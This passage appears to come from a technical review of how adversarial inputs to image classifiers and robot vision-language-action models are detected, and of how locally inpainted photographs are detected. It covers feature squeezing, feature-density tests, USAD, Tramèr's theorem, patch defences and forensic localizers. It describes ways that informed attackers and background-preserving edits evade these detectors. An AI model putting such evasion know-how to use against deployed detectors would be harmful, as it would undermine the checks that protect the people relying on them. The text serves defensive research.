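However, that test is a weak measure of progress. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports scores of 17.0% and 20.7% for two retraining methods, but the test has only 135 pairs, so the gap is about five pairs. The pairs also come from a search for one CLIP model's failures, so a different encoder may score higher without being better in general.

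Blind spots in the encoder can carry over to the models built on it. Across the nine kinds of detail in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the scores of two vision-language models that use CLIP correlated above 0.7 with CLIP's own. Mixing in DINOv2's features helped one such model recognize details but made it worse at following instructions.

Low resolution must hide some edits, because a detail 15 pixels wide becomes smaller than one pixel when a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 224. But resolution explains little of the failure on the CLIP-blind pairs, whose differences are easy to see. Raising the input from 224 to 336 pixels moved CLIP's score from 19.3% to 20.0%, and larger inputs slightly lowered the scores of two other encoders. Vo and colleagues also found that enlarging pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels made little difference.

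Their experiments suggest instead that the models rely on prior knowledge. Removing the background raised counting accuracy by 21 points without making the extra leg or stripe any larger. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. Familiar surroundings and names evidently make the usual answer more likely, even when the pixels that contradict it are clearly visible.

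## Detecting inputs built to fool a classifier

A classifier that small edits can fool may still be safe to use if another program detects the edits. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it detects a manipulated picture. It also points out that an online service may catch attackers before they succeed. The one-pixel attack needed more than 12,000 evaluations per success on average, so an unusual number of alarms from one customer could reveal the attack even if the detector missed most of the pictures.

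### Averages and maxima

Suppose an adversarial-input detector computes 1,024 readings from a CIFAR-10 picture, one for each pixel, such as the difference between the pixel and its neighbours. Assume the readings are independent and that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in an unaltered picture. The detector could combine them into a single score by averaging them or taking the largest.

The average varies much less than a single reading. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is 1/√1,024, or 1/32. An edit that raises one reading by d raises the average by d/1,024, which in standard errors is

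$$\frac{d/1{,}024}{1/32} = \frac{d}{32}.$$

A reading six standard deviations too high is extraordinary, but it moves the average by less than 0.2 standard errors.

A test on the largest reading handles this case well. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, all 1,024 readings must stay below the threshold t in 95% of unaltered pictures. If Φ(t) is the chance that one reading stays below t, then Φ(t)¹⁰²⁴ = 0.95, so t is about 3.9. A reading raised by 6 nearly always exceeds this threshold.

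A faint change to the whole picture reverses the result. Raising every reading by 0.1 moves the average by 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 standard errors, but raises the largest reading by only 0.1. The table shows how often, in per cent, each test raises an alarm when both look only for increases and have a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Change | Test on the average | Test on the largest reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
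| One reading raised by 6 | 7 | 98 |
| Every reading raised by 0.1 | 94 | 7 |
| A block of 5 by 5 readings, each raised by 2 | 47 | 55 |

Neither test does well on the block, which resembles a patch. A third test could average the readings in every 5-by-5 window and take the largest average. Each average has a standard error of 1/5, so the block raises the average of the window that covers it by ten standard errors. With 784 window positions, the threshold is at most about 3.8 standard errors, so this test would practically never miss the block. But it works this well because its window is the same size as the block.

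The test on the largest reading responds to any extreme value, whatever its cause. A dead pixel in the camera or a glint on a wet road can raise one reading by 6, just as an attacker can. Raising the threshold to 8 would prevent these false alarms, but the test would then catch the attacker's pixel only about 2% of the time.

A semantic edit can pass all three tests. If someone repaints a red car blue and the new paint has the same fine texture and noise as the old, the readings and any score computed from them follow the same distribution as before. The test therefore flags 5% of edited pictures, the same rate as for unaltered ones. Detecting such an edit requires a different kind of reading.

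(Real photographs are less convenient than this model. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other and extreme readings are more common, so engineers have to set thresholds using real pictures.)

### Comparing answers before and after smoothing

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, looks for edits whose effect disappears when the picture loses some detail. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record its probabilities.
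2. Make simplified copies, for example by smoothing the picture or reducing the number of colour levels.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. Raise an alarm if the probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives an attacked picture of a dog probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.05 for everything else. After smoothing, these become 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, so the absolute differences add up to 0.90. For an unaltered dog picture, smoothing might lower the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.86, with a total difference of 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 on the total difference would separate the two pictures.

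Median smoothing suits sparse edits because it replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If a white pixel of 255 has eight neighbours with values from 90 to 96, the middle of the nine values is also between 90 and 96, and the white dot vanishes. Reducing the colour depth leaves the dot unchanged, because white is still white with only two levels per channel.

Colour reduction works better on faint changes. Reducing each channel to eight levels, about 36 apart, turns both 100 and 108 into 109, so a shift of 8 disappears. In about 22% of cases, though, such a shift crosses a rounding boundary and grows to about 36. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that a detector needs to combine several squeezing methods to handle different types of attack.

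Xu and colleagues tested combined squeezers on eleven attacks. Two of these, JSMA and one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, limit the number of changed pixels. The detector caught 98% of attacked pictures on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. These rates combine all the attacks, so they don't show how well the method handles sparse edits. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), calls colour reduction and median smoothing "extremely effective" against JSMA.

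If 10 of 1,000 pictures have been altered to fool the classifier, a detector with these CIFAR-10 rates catches eight or nine of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the unaltered ones.

The attackers in these experiments also didn't know about the detector. Xu and colleagues argue that feature squeezing makes an informed attacker's task considerably harder, but they don't claim it makes success impossible. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that many earlier detectors failed against attackers who knew about them.

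Feature squeezing should be much weaker against patches. In a 50-by-50-pixel patch, nearly every pixel's neighbours are also in the patch, so a small median filter leaves most of the pattern in place. The classifier may then give the same wrong answer for the original and the smoothed copy, leaving no disagreement to detect. Horiba and colleagues cite an earlier robot study in which blurring and JPEG compression gave limited protection against patches.

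Smooth semantic edits have the same advantage. Bhattad and colleagues' recoloured pictures often survived JPEG compression. A hue shift across a whole object should survive median smoothing at least as well, because neighbouring pixels shift together.

### Unusual internal features

An edit that fools a classifier changes its final scores, so it must also change the features, which are the internal values the last layer uses to compute those scores. A detector can therefore look for unusual features instead of examining the pixels. This should work for sparse edits, patches and semantic edits, as long as they produce features that ordinary pictures rarely produce.

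One early detector, by Feinman and colleagues, measures how crowded that place is. It runs the picture through the classifier and takes the list of numbers z from the last hidden layer. It then compares z with the features z₁, …, zₙ of known clean pictures. A simple density score is

$$\text{density}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{b^2}\right),$$

where b sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. If all the clean pictures lie at distance b, the score is 0.37. At twice that distance it is 0.018, about 20 times lower. Feinman and colleagues combined such a density with an estimate of the classifier's uncertainty.

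Ma and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimensionality instead, which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points are spread evenly along a line, and quadruples it if they are spread evenly over a surface. If a picture has 10 neighbours within some radius and 80 within twice that radius, its local dimensionality is 3, because 80/10 = 2³. Ma and colleagues found higher values around attacked pictures than around normal ones.

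Both detectors measure how unusual an input is, not whether someone built it to fool the classifier. A clean photograph of a rare dog breed may have few neighbours, while a successful attack may move the features of a dog picture into the middle of those from cat pictures. A car recoloured blue may also have ordinary features, in which case both detectors should miss the edit.

A detector can also learn which features matter by training on attacked examples. Horiba and colleagues did this to detect patches in the camera images of the robot-control model π0.5. They averaged the internal values at an early layer of its language model and trained a linear probe on the averages. The probe computes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability of attack. They chose the alarm threshold on separate data to keep the false-alarm rate below 2%.

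When the patch appeared three times in each run, the probe caught 81.8% of appearances with a false-alarm rate of 0.39%. With ten appearances, the rates were 84.9% and 0.71%. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 92.7% to 96.5%, despite the higher false-alarm rate, because the patch appeared more often. If it appeared in only one of every 1,000 images, about 17% of the probe's alarms would be correct, assuming the detection and false-alarm rates from the three-appearance runs.

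These are good results for judging single moments, but Horiba and colleagues used one kind of patch attack and left unseen attacks for future work. They also tried weakening an internal feature associated with the patch whenever the probe raised an alarm. When the patch appeared ten times per run, this increased π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%. Weakening the feature all the time instead reduced the success rate to 16.2%. On clean images, constant weakening reduced it from 54.4% to 35.2%.

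A perfect detector would hardly have improved the robot's success rate. When the program was given the exact times the patch was present, the robot succeeded in 29.2% of runs. This is slightly lower than with the probe, but the difference could be due to chance with 500 runs. The main difficulty was repairing the damage after detection.

### Finding the patch

A patch occupies one region, so a detector can try to find the region as well as raise an alarm. Some programs rely on the patch's appearance. Zhu and colleagues describe three of them:

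- PAD looks for a region that has little to do with its surroundings and differs from them in its image statistics. A separate segmentation model then refines the outline.
- APEX extracts suspicious regions using signs such as blur and sharp boundaries, and fills them in from the surrounding structure.
- DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model both to find the patch and to restore the picture.

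These cues work well for the colourful, noisy squares that many attacks produce. They work less well for a patch that resembles an ordinary picture, such as the one in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. A genuine sticker or poster may also look out of place. A few scattered pixels don't form a region with a boundary, and a well-made semantic edit may have no unusual boundary.

The other approach looks for a region with too much influence on the answer. The masking defences described earlier do this when they warn that hiding one region changes the label, and their proofs show when that warning must occur. RECLAIM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a robot model's attention as a guide to influence, without a proof:

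1. Record how much attention the model gives to each part of the image over time, and favour parts that hold its attention steadily.
2. Reduce the scores of parts covered by the robot's own arm and gripper, whose positions the program knows.
3. Edit each remaining suspicious region in several ways, and run the model on every edited image.
4. Measure how much attention the region loses and whether the model becomes more certain about its next movement.
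5. Check that two different kinds of edit to the same region leave the attention elsewhere similar.
6. Use the best edit that passes these checks, or leave the image alone if none does.

If a region receives 40% of the model's attention before an edit and 10% afterwards, its relative loss is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.40 = 75%. High attention alone doesn't prove that the region contains a patch. For example, a robot told to pick up a bowl should attend to the bowl, and hiding the bowl could make the task fail. The remaining checks reduce this risk but can't show why a region is influential.

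In simulation, OpenVLA's success rate was 68.75% without a patch and 0% under the UADA patch. RECLAIM raised the rate under that patch to 52.92%, and a faster version of PAD raised it to 40.83%. Across four patch attacks, success rates with RECLAIM ranged from 38.33% to 54.58%. These figures depend on both finding and repairing the patch, so they are not detection rates. RECLAIM took about 0.55 seconds per control step on average, which could be too slow for some robots.

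Measuring how much a region influences a classifier's answer is a poor way to detect semantic edits. Hiding a repainted digit on a speed-limit sign will change the answer, but hiding the original digit would have changed it too.

### Judging a batch of pictures

The strongest recent results for sparse edits come from *USAD*, published in June 2026. It gives one result for each batch of pictures, usually 50, and doesn't identify which ones were attacked. It compares the batch with a reference set of clean pictures in two ways, both using features from the layer just before the classifier's output.

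The first comparison measures how spread out the features are. A Gaussian kernel gives each pair of pictures a similarity between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical features. The spread is then

$$V = 1 - \text{average similarity between different pictures},$$

and the test statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.30 in the clean set and 0.45 in the batch, the spreads are 0.70 and 0.55 and the statistic is 0.15² = 0.0225. Squaring makes an unusually narrow spread count as much as an unusually wide one.

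The other comparison measures stability. USAD adds very faint random noise to each picture 200 times and records how the features vary. Attacked pictures often lie near a boundary between labels, where small disturbances tend to have unusual effects. USAD combines the results of both comparisons, allowing for their overlap.

To set the threshold, it pools the clean pictures and the batch, shuffles them into two new groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the combined statistic, repeating this 100 times. If the batch is clean, the original grouping is statistically equivalent to a shuffled one, so its statistic will be among the highest 5% at most 5% of the time. This controls the false-alarm rate without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, provided the clean pictures and a clean batch come from the same source.

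In tests on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, USAD detected sPGD, the sparse gradient attack, with a power of 1.000 in nearly all cases. The spread comparison alone did about as well. Sparse edits therefore do not always escape detection. An edit to ten pixels may barely change an average over the picture, but it can still clearly change the classifier's features.

Those batches contained only successfully attacked pictures, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. Detection is much harder when most of the batch is clean. The table shows USAD's alarm rate, in per cent, under a different attack that shifted every value by up to 8/255.

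| Share of attacked pictures | 50 pictures | 200 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

A batch of 50 pictures with one attacked picture in it triggered the alarm 5% of the time, no more often than the accepted false-alarm rate. Someone who needs to fool a classifier only once could therefore go undetected among ordinary users.

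Larger batches help less than one might expect. The difference that USAD measures shrinks in proportion to the share of attacked pictures, and statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving the share therefore requires about four times as many effective samples. With n reference pictures and m in the batch, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}.$$

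The experiments used 100 reference pictures, so a batch of 50 gives an effective sample size of 33 and a batch of 1,000 gives 91. Raising it above 100 would require a larger reference set.

The frames of a video clip form a natural batch, since an attack can affect many of them. In a test on 65 successfully attacked videos, each represented by 40 frames, USAD detected 81.5% with no false alarms. The videos showed only two kinds of activity, and the test compared each clip with clean frames of the same activity.

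*USAD* also tests attackers who knew about the detector, but only with changes spread across the whole picture. One attack tried to fool the classifier while keeping the combined statistic low. With changes limited to 4/255, USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten pictures and all batches of 30 or more. Using the spread comparison alone, detection on batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%, so the stability comparison was needed.

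A second informed attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's method, was more effective. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50, and PFD, which judges pictures one at a time, detected none of the attacked pictures. These results don't show what an informed attacker could achieve with ten or twenty pixels, because that attacker would have fewer values to adjust but could change each by much more than 4/255.

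### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proves that noticing something is wrong with a picture is closer in difficulty to recovering the correct label than it seems. With unlimited computing time, anyone can turn a detector that works against all changes up to size ε into a classifier that works against all changes up to ε/2.

A detector here is a program that either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust on a clean picture if it labels that picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered within the allowed limit. A detector that rejects every picture is therefore not robust.

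Take a detector that is robust for a picture of a dog against any change to 20 pixels. The following procedure classifies the picture correctly after an attacker has changed up to ten:

1. Give the altered picture to the detector. If the detector assigns a label, return it.
2. If the detector rejects the picture, search all pictures that differ from it in at most ten pixels.
3. Find one that the detector accepts, and return its label.

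The search in step 2 must succeed because the original dog picture differs from the attacked picture in at most ten pixels and the detector accepts it. The search may find another picture first, but the detector will also label that one "dog". The attacker changed at most ten pixels and the search changed at most ten more, so the picture it finds differs from the original in at most 20. The detector must either reject such a picture or label it "dog", and it accepted this one.

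The same relationship exists in codes for sending messages. If a sender repeats each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

The procedure is far too slow to use in practice, because a CIFAR-10 picture has more than 10²³ sets of ten pixels, even before the search considers their colours. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. If a detector's claimed performance implies that a slow classifier far better than any known one exists, the detector is either a major breakthrough or, more likely, has not yet been tested against a strong enough attack.

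He applied this check to 14 detectors, including feature squeezing, the feature-based methods of Feinman et al., Ma et al. and Lee et al., and a detector by Miller et al. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier mistakes, and subtracted the total from 100%. The result can only understate the paper's claim, because one picture may count as more than one kind of error. The table compares five of the results, in per cent, with those of the best classifiers available at the time.

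| Detector | Dataset and limit on the change | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best robust accuracy at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67 | 54 |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | at least 43 | 36 |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99 | 72 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81 | 59 |
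| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | at least 75 | 30 |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known. Feinman and colleagues' detector implied a modest improvement, but Miller and colleagues' result would have more than doubled the record. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attacks designed to evade them.

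These results would not be surprising if slow classifiers were much easier to build than fast ones, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has settled whether they are. He argues that current classifiers seem to lack training data rather than computing power, since adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures but not on new ones. His construction uses extra computation when it classifies a picture, but no extra training data.

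Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Detection has the advantage of covering changes about twice as large, but it doesn't avoid the underlying difficulty.

The theorem covers sparse edits because it holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of changed pixels. A detector that handled every 20-pixel edit on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures would therefore imply the existence of a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy against ten-pixel edits. The sAT network, which Zhong and Liu trained against sparse edits, kept only 59.2% under a ten-pixel Sparse-RS attack, so a claim to have built such a detector would need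 very strong evidence. USAD's perfect scores don't conflict with the theorem, which concerns detectors that judge one picture at a time, as USAD does not.

The theorem doesn't cover patches, because its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which fails for patch size. Adding a small patch in one corner and another in the opposite corner makes two small changes, but no single small patch could cover both. The proof therefore doesn't limit how much easier it is to detect a patch than to classify the picture correctly.

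## Detecting locally edited photographs

Forensic detectors classify a photograph as edited or unedited (image-level detection) and map the suspect pixels (pixel-level detection).

Many image-level detectors are trained on entirely generated pictures, so they learn traces that run through the whole picture. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, give the example of regular patterns in fine detail that appear when a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size. Other forensic methods rely instead on traces left by the camera. A sensor's pixels each respond to light slightly differently, so every camera adds a faint fixed pattern to its photographs, and a generated region lacks that pattern.

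Programs called localizers map the edited parts of a picture by looking for places that don't match the rest. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. CAT-Net looks for traces of compression, since a pasted region may have a different compression history from its surroundings. TruFor combines the picture's colours with a map of its noise, and ObjectFormer checks whether small patches are consistent with the objects around them. Some newer localizers, such as SIDA, build on vision-language models and also explain their results in words.

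### A small edit in a large photograph

Many detectors shrink a photograph before examining it. For example, if a replaced face covers 200 by 200 pixels of a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph, a detector that resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 reduces the edit to about 11 by 15 pixels (200 × 224/4,000 = 11.2 wide and 200 × 224/3,000 ≈ 14.9 high).

After the picture is shrunk, the edit still covers 0.33% of it, but most of the detail inside the edit is gone. Each new pixel replaces about 239 old ones. If the resizing program averages them, and the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, the noise becomes about 15 times weaker. Little then remains of the signal used by detectors that rely on noise or fine texture.

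Cropping preserves the detail but may leave out the edit. A 224-by-224 crop from the centre covers only 0.4% of this photograph, and an edit in a random position would overlap it less than 2% of the time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, list the input sizes of ten detectors, which handle the problem in different ways:

- PE-518 resizes every picture to 518 by 518, so the edited face would be about 26 by 35 pixels.
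- DDA takes one crop of 336 by 336 from the centre, less than 1% of the photograph.
- B-Free shrinks the longest side to 2,048 pixels and takes five crops of 504 by 504. Together they cover about 40% of the picture, and an edit inside one of them would be about 102 by 102 pixels.

Higher resolution improves detection less than this arithmetic suggests. PE-336 and PE-518 have the same design but different input sizes. On 600 generated or edited pictures, PE-336 detected 20.5% and PE-518 detected 22.8%. However, PE-518 wrongly flagged only 1.7% of genuine photographs, compared with 8.6% for PE-336.

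### What the unedited background reveals

Even a detector that keeps all the detail may not be responding to the edit. Nebioglu and colleagues tested this with inpainting, which fills a chosen region of a photograph with new content.

In latent diffusion, the usual editing method, an encoder first compresses the photograph into a grid of numbers with sides one-eighth as long. A diffusion model fills in the chosen region of that grid, and a decoder turns the grid back into a full-sized picture. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. Because the decoder generates every pixel of the final picture, it also slightly changes the parts nobody meant to edit.

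Most of what it loses is fine noise. Suppose a photograph shows a plain wall with a brightness of 100, and the camera's noise moves each pixel up or down by about 3. The compressed grid has room for the wall's brightness but not for the noise at every pixel, so the decoder draws a nearly smooth wall. In symbols, if x is the photograph and z is the compressed grid, the variation in x has two parts:

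$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)\big].$$

Training pushes an autoencoder's decoder towards the average of all the photographs that would be encoded as the same grid. Its output therefore keeps the variation that the grid records and loses the rest, including the noise. Real autoencoders only approximate this, but when Nebioglu and colleagues separated the stages of inpainting, the autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the change in the background's frequency pattern.

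### Inpainting Exchange

For their main experiment, Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 triplets from collections of faces, streets, everyday scenes and interiors. Each triplet contains an original photograph, an ordinary inpainted version and an "exchanged" version, which has the same generated content as the inpainted version but the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region. A detector that recognises generated content should therefore do about equally well on both edited versions.

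The table shows results, in per cent, for seven of the 16 systems. Accuracy gives equal weight to original and edited pictures. Hive Moderation and Sightengine are commercial services, each tested on 1,000 images.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary inpainting | Accuracy, exchanged | Edits caught, ordinary | Edits caught, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 89.0 | 11.4 |
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 | 97.9 | 19.5 |
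| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 | 97.5 | 64.9 |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6 | 56.2 | 66.0 | 38.1 |
| UnivFD | 55.2 | 55.0 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4 | 54.8 | 83.4 | 10.2 |
| Sightengine | 92.6 | 55.5 | 86.2 | 12.0 |

Accuracy was near 55% because most detectors accepted nearly every image as unedited rather than classifying images at random. Corvi2023 still accepted more than 99% of the original photographs but missed 88.6% of the exchanged edits. UnivFD's accuracy barely fell because it had caught few edits to begin with. Among the 16 detectors, those that did best on ordinary inpainting generally lost the most accuracy.

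A further experiment changed one part of the picture at a time to separate the possible causes. The table shows how often Corvi2023 classified each kind of picture as fake.

| Picture | Called fake (%) |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1 |
| Original photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no edit | 91 |
| Re-rendered background with the original object put back | 88 |
| Ordinary inpainting | 89 |
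| Exchanged picture | 11 |
| Inpainting by RePaint, which works directly on pixels | 10 |

Corvi2023 flagged 91% of photographs that contained no generated object. Putting the original object back into an inpainted picture lowered the rate by one point, while restoring the background lowered it by 78 points. The detector was evidently responding to the re-rendered background and hardly at all to the new content. The seam around the edit cannot be the only reason detectors failed on exchanged pictures, because Corvi2023 also missed RePaint's pictures, which have no such seam.

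The edited region did contain usable evidence. When Corvi2023 received only that region, its accuracy was about 75% for both versions. Its accuracy was only 55.4% on the complete exchanged picture, so the original background masked the evidence, much as averaging over a whole picture masks one extreme value.

### The size of the edit and the effect of retraining

Half of the edits in these triplets cover less than about 4% of the picture, and 76% cover at most a fifth. For edits of up to 5%, Nebioglu and colleagues report a gap of 44 points between ordinary and exchanged pictures, although both contain the same generated pixels. Detecting small edits therefore depends largely on clues in the background. The gap narrowed as edits grew, because larger edits contain more generated content and leave less background.

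B-Free, the best detector on exchanged pictures, was weaker on small edits but probably still did much better than guessing. It scored 56% on pictures with edits covering up to a fifth of the area, which the paper describes as close to chance. That score can't be an accuracy, because these are three-quarters of the pictures, and even a perfect score on the rest would give an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 81.1%. The 56% fits as the share of edits caught, which would put B-Free's accuracy on these pictures at about 77%.

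Nebioglu and colleagues also analyse how much evidence remains in principle. They measure the difference between the distributions of real and edited pictures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and split it into a background part and a part for the edited region:

$$D = D_{\text{background}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{region, given background}}\big].$$

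Restoring the background makes the first part zero. The second part may grow, because a smooth generated region now sits beside noisy original pixels. The proof assumes that the second part grows by less than the first part shrinks. It lowers an upper limit on the accuracy any detector could reach, but doesn't show that 55% is the best possible accuracy.

Retraining confirms that exchanged pictures retain some evidence of editing. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained a CLIP network on exchanged pictures, its accuracy on new ones was 75.3%, compared with 59.8% for the same network trained on ordinary inpainting. But its accuracy on ordinary inpainting was only 68.8%, compared with 98.4% for the other network. They therefore recommend training on an equal mixture of both versions. Compared with training on ordinary inpainting alone, the mixture raised accuracy on exchanged pictures by 11.4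 points and lowered it on ordinary inpainting by 6.4 points, to 88.8%. The best detector trained on a mixture still reached only 69.4% on exchanged pictures, and 58.6% when they came from an unfamiliar inpainting program. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points for each tenfold increase in training data. At that rate, reaching 95% would require more than 2,000 times as many pictures.

These results concern inpainting with an autoencoder. They don't show which features detectors use in pictures edited by hand, and the test did not cover commercial editors that don't reveal which region they changed.

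### Deciding which pixels count as altered

A localizer is scored on marking the right pixels, so it can't succeed by flagging the whole background. Most collections define the right pixels as those inside the object mask, the outline of the region that the editing program received as its target. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* that this mislabels pixels, because some inside the outline stay the same, while changes to shadows, reflections or neighbouring colours can extend beyond it.

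Suppose an object mask covers 10,000 pixels, and an edit changes 6,000 pixels inside the mask and 1,000 outside it. Scored against the mask, a localizer that marks exactly the 7,000 changed pixels gets an intersection over union (IoU) of 6,000/11,000, or about 0.55. A localizer that marks the whole mask gets a perfect 1, even though it includes 4,000 unchanged pixels and misses the 1,000 changed pixels outside the mask.

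Shang and colleagues instead compare the edited picture with the original. Their collection, PIXAR, has more than 380,000 pairs for training and 40,000 for testing, and labels each pixel by the rule

$$M_\tau = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad |I_{\text{original}} - I_{\text{edited}}| > \tau.$$

The threshold τ is normally 0.05, so a grey pixel must change by at least 13 steps on a scale from 0 to 255 to count. A lower threshold includes fainter changes, which may come from an editor re-rendering the background, and a higher one keeps only the strongest. The two pictures must also line up, so Shang and colleagues first match features between them and correct any shift.

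Labels based on pixel differences can miss parts of a replaced object when the new object resembles the old one. If an editor replaces one black oven with another, most pixels may change by fewer than 13 steps, so the label leaves out much of the new oven. Shang and colleagues discard pairs in which the altered pixels overlap the object mask by less than 20%. This removes misleading labels, but also some of the most convincing replacements.

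### Detection and location on PIXAR

The table shows how often each detector caught PIXAR's edited pictures and accepted its real ones, in per cent. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates. PIXAR is the name of both the picture collection and Shang and colleagues' own detectors.

| Detector | Edited pictures caught | Real pictures accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
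| CnnSpot | 0.6 | 99.4 | 50.0 |
| SIDA-7B | 13.6 | 88.2 | 50.9 |
| SIDA-13B | 42.8 | 62.0 | 52.4 |
| AntifakePrompt | 99.9 | 0.01 | 50.0 |
| PIXAR-7B | 74.9 | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| PIXAR-13B | 66.7 | 93.4 | 80.1 |

AntifakePrompt caught nearly every edit because it flagged nearly every picture. About 85% of the test pictures are edited, so flagging everything gives an ordinary accuracy of about 85%, higher than PIXAR-7B's 77%. AntifakePrompt also gets the highest F1 score for edited pictures, which combines the share of edits caught with the share of flagged pictures that are actually edited. Its balanced accuracy, however, shows that it can't tell edited pictures from unedited ones.

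The PIXAR detectors have an advantage over the others because they trained on this collection. All the detectors had difficulty finding the altered pixels (see the next table). "Lite" marks a version trained on a smaller set with the new pixel labels. LISA and SIDA trained on the same smaller set, but with object masks instead.

| Model | Altered pixels marked (%) | Pixel AUC (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
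| LISA-7B | 10.0 | 55.0 | 8.3 |
| SIDA-7B | 15.0 | 55.0 | 11.8 |
| FakeShield | 10.7 | 52.0 | 9.3 |
| PIXAR-7B-Lite | 26.4 | 55.2 | 15.0 |
| PIXAR-7B | 29.8 | 62.2 | 18.1 |
| PIXAR-13B | 33.6 | 62.2 | 19.3 |

Changing the labels raised the IoU from 11.8% to 15.0%. (The paper's text gives a larger gain, from 6.9% to 14.9%, which doesn't match its table.) But the AUC, the chance that an altered pixel gets a higher score than an unaltered one, barely changed. The Lite model seems to have learned to mark more pixels without getting much better at separating altered pixels from unaltered ones. It also had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of label used to score it. The larger training set raised the AUC to 62.2%, which is still closer to guessing (50%) than to a reliable map.

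The training edits all came from one family of editing models, Qwen-Image. PIXAR-7B reached an IoU of 26.3% on test edits by Qwen-Image but 11.7% on those by GPT-Image-1.5. A localizer may therefore learn features specific to one editor and locate another editor's changes much less accurately.

### Edits that look plausible

A localizer might also find an edit because the result looks strange. To test this, Zhuang and colleagues had editing programs replace the same object in two ways, which they call plausible and anomalous. At a formal dining table, for example, the plausible edit might replace a chair with another chair, and the anomalous edit might replace it with a traffic barrier. Their dataset, PAPE, contains 47,747 sets of a photograph and its two edits, made from 6,500 photographs with four editing programs.

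A separate program estimated a mask for each edit, and Zhuang and colleagues kept a pair of edits only if their masks had an IoU of at least 0.5. They then ran nine public localizers on pictures from three sources. The average IoU was lower for plausible edits in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The table shows results for five of the localizers on two of the sources.

| Localizer | COCO: plausible | COCO: anomalous | Places: plausible | Places: anomalous |
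|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.084 |
| TruFor | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.156 |
| ForgeryTalker | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.176 |
| ObjectFormer | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.145 | 0.200 |
| FMAE | 0.178 | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.232 |

Anomalous objects might be easier to locate because they change the pixels more. To control for this, Zhuang and colleagues measured the average pixel change inside each mask and kept only pairs in which the smaller change was at least 90% of the larger. For example, a pair with average changes of 0.25 for the plausible edit and 0.27 for the anomalous one would stay, because the ratio is 0.93. This left 28.4% of the test pairs, and plausible edits were still harder to locate in 25 of the 27 comparisons. Matching pairs by mask area instead gave the same result in 26 of 27.

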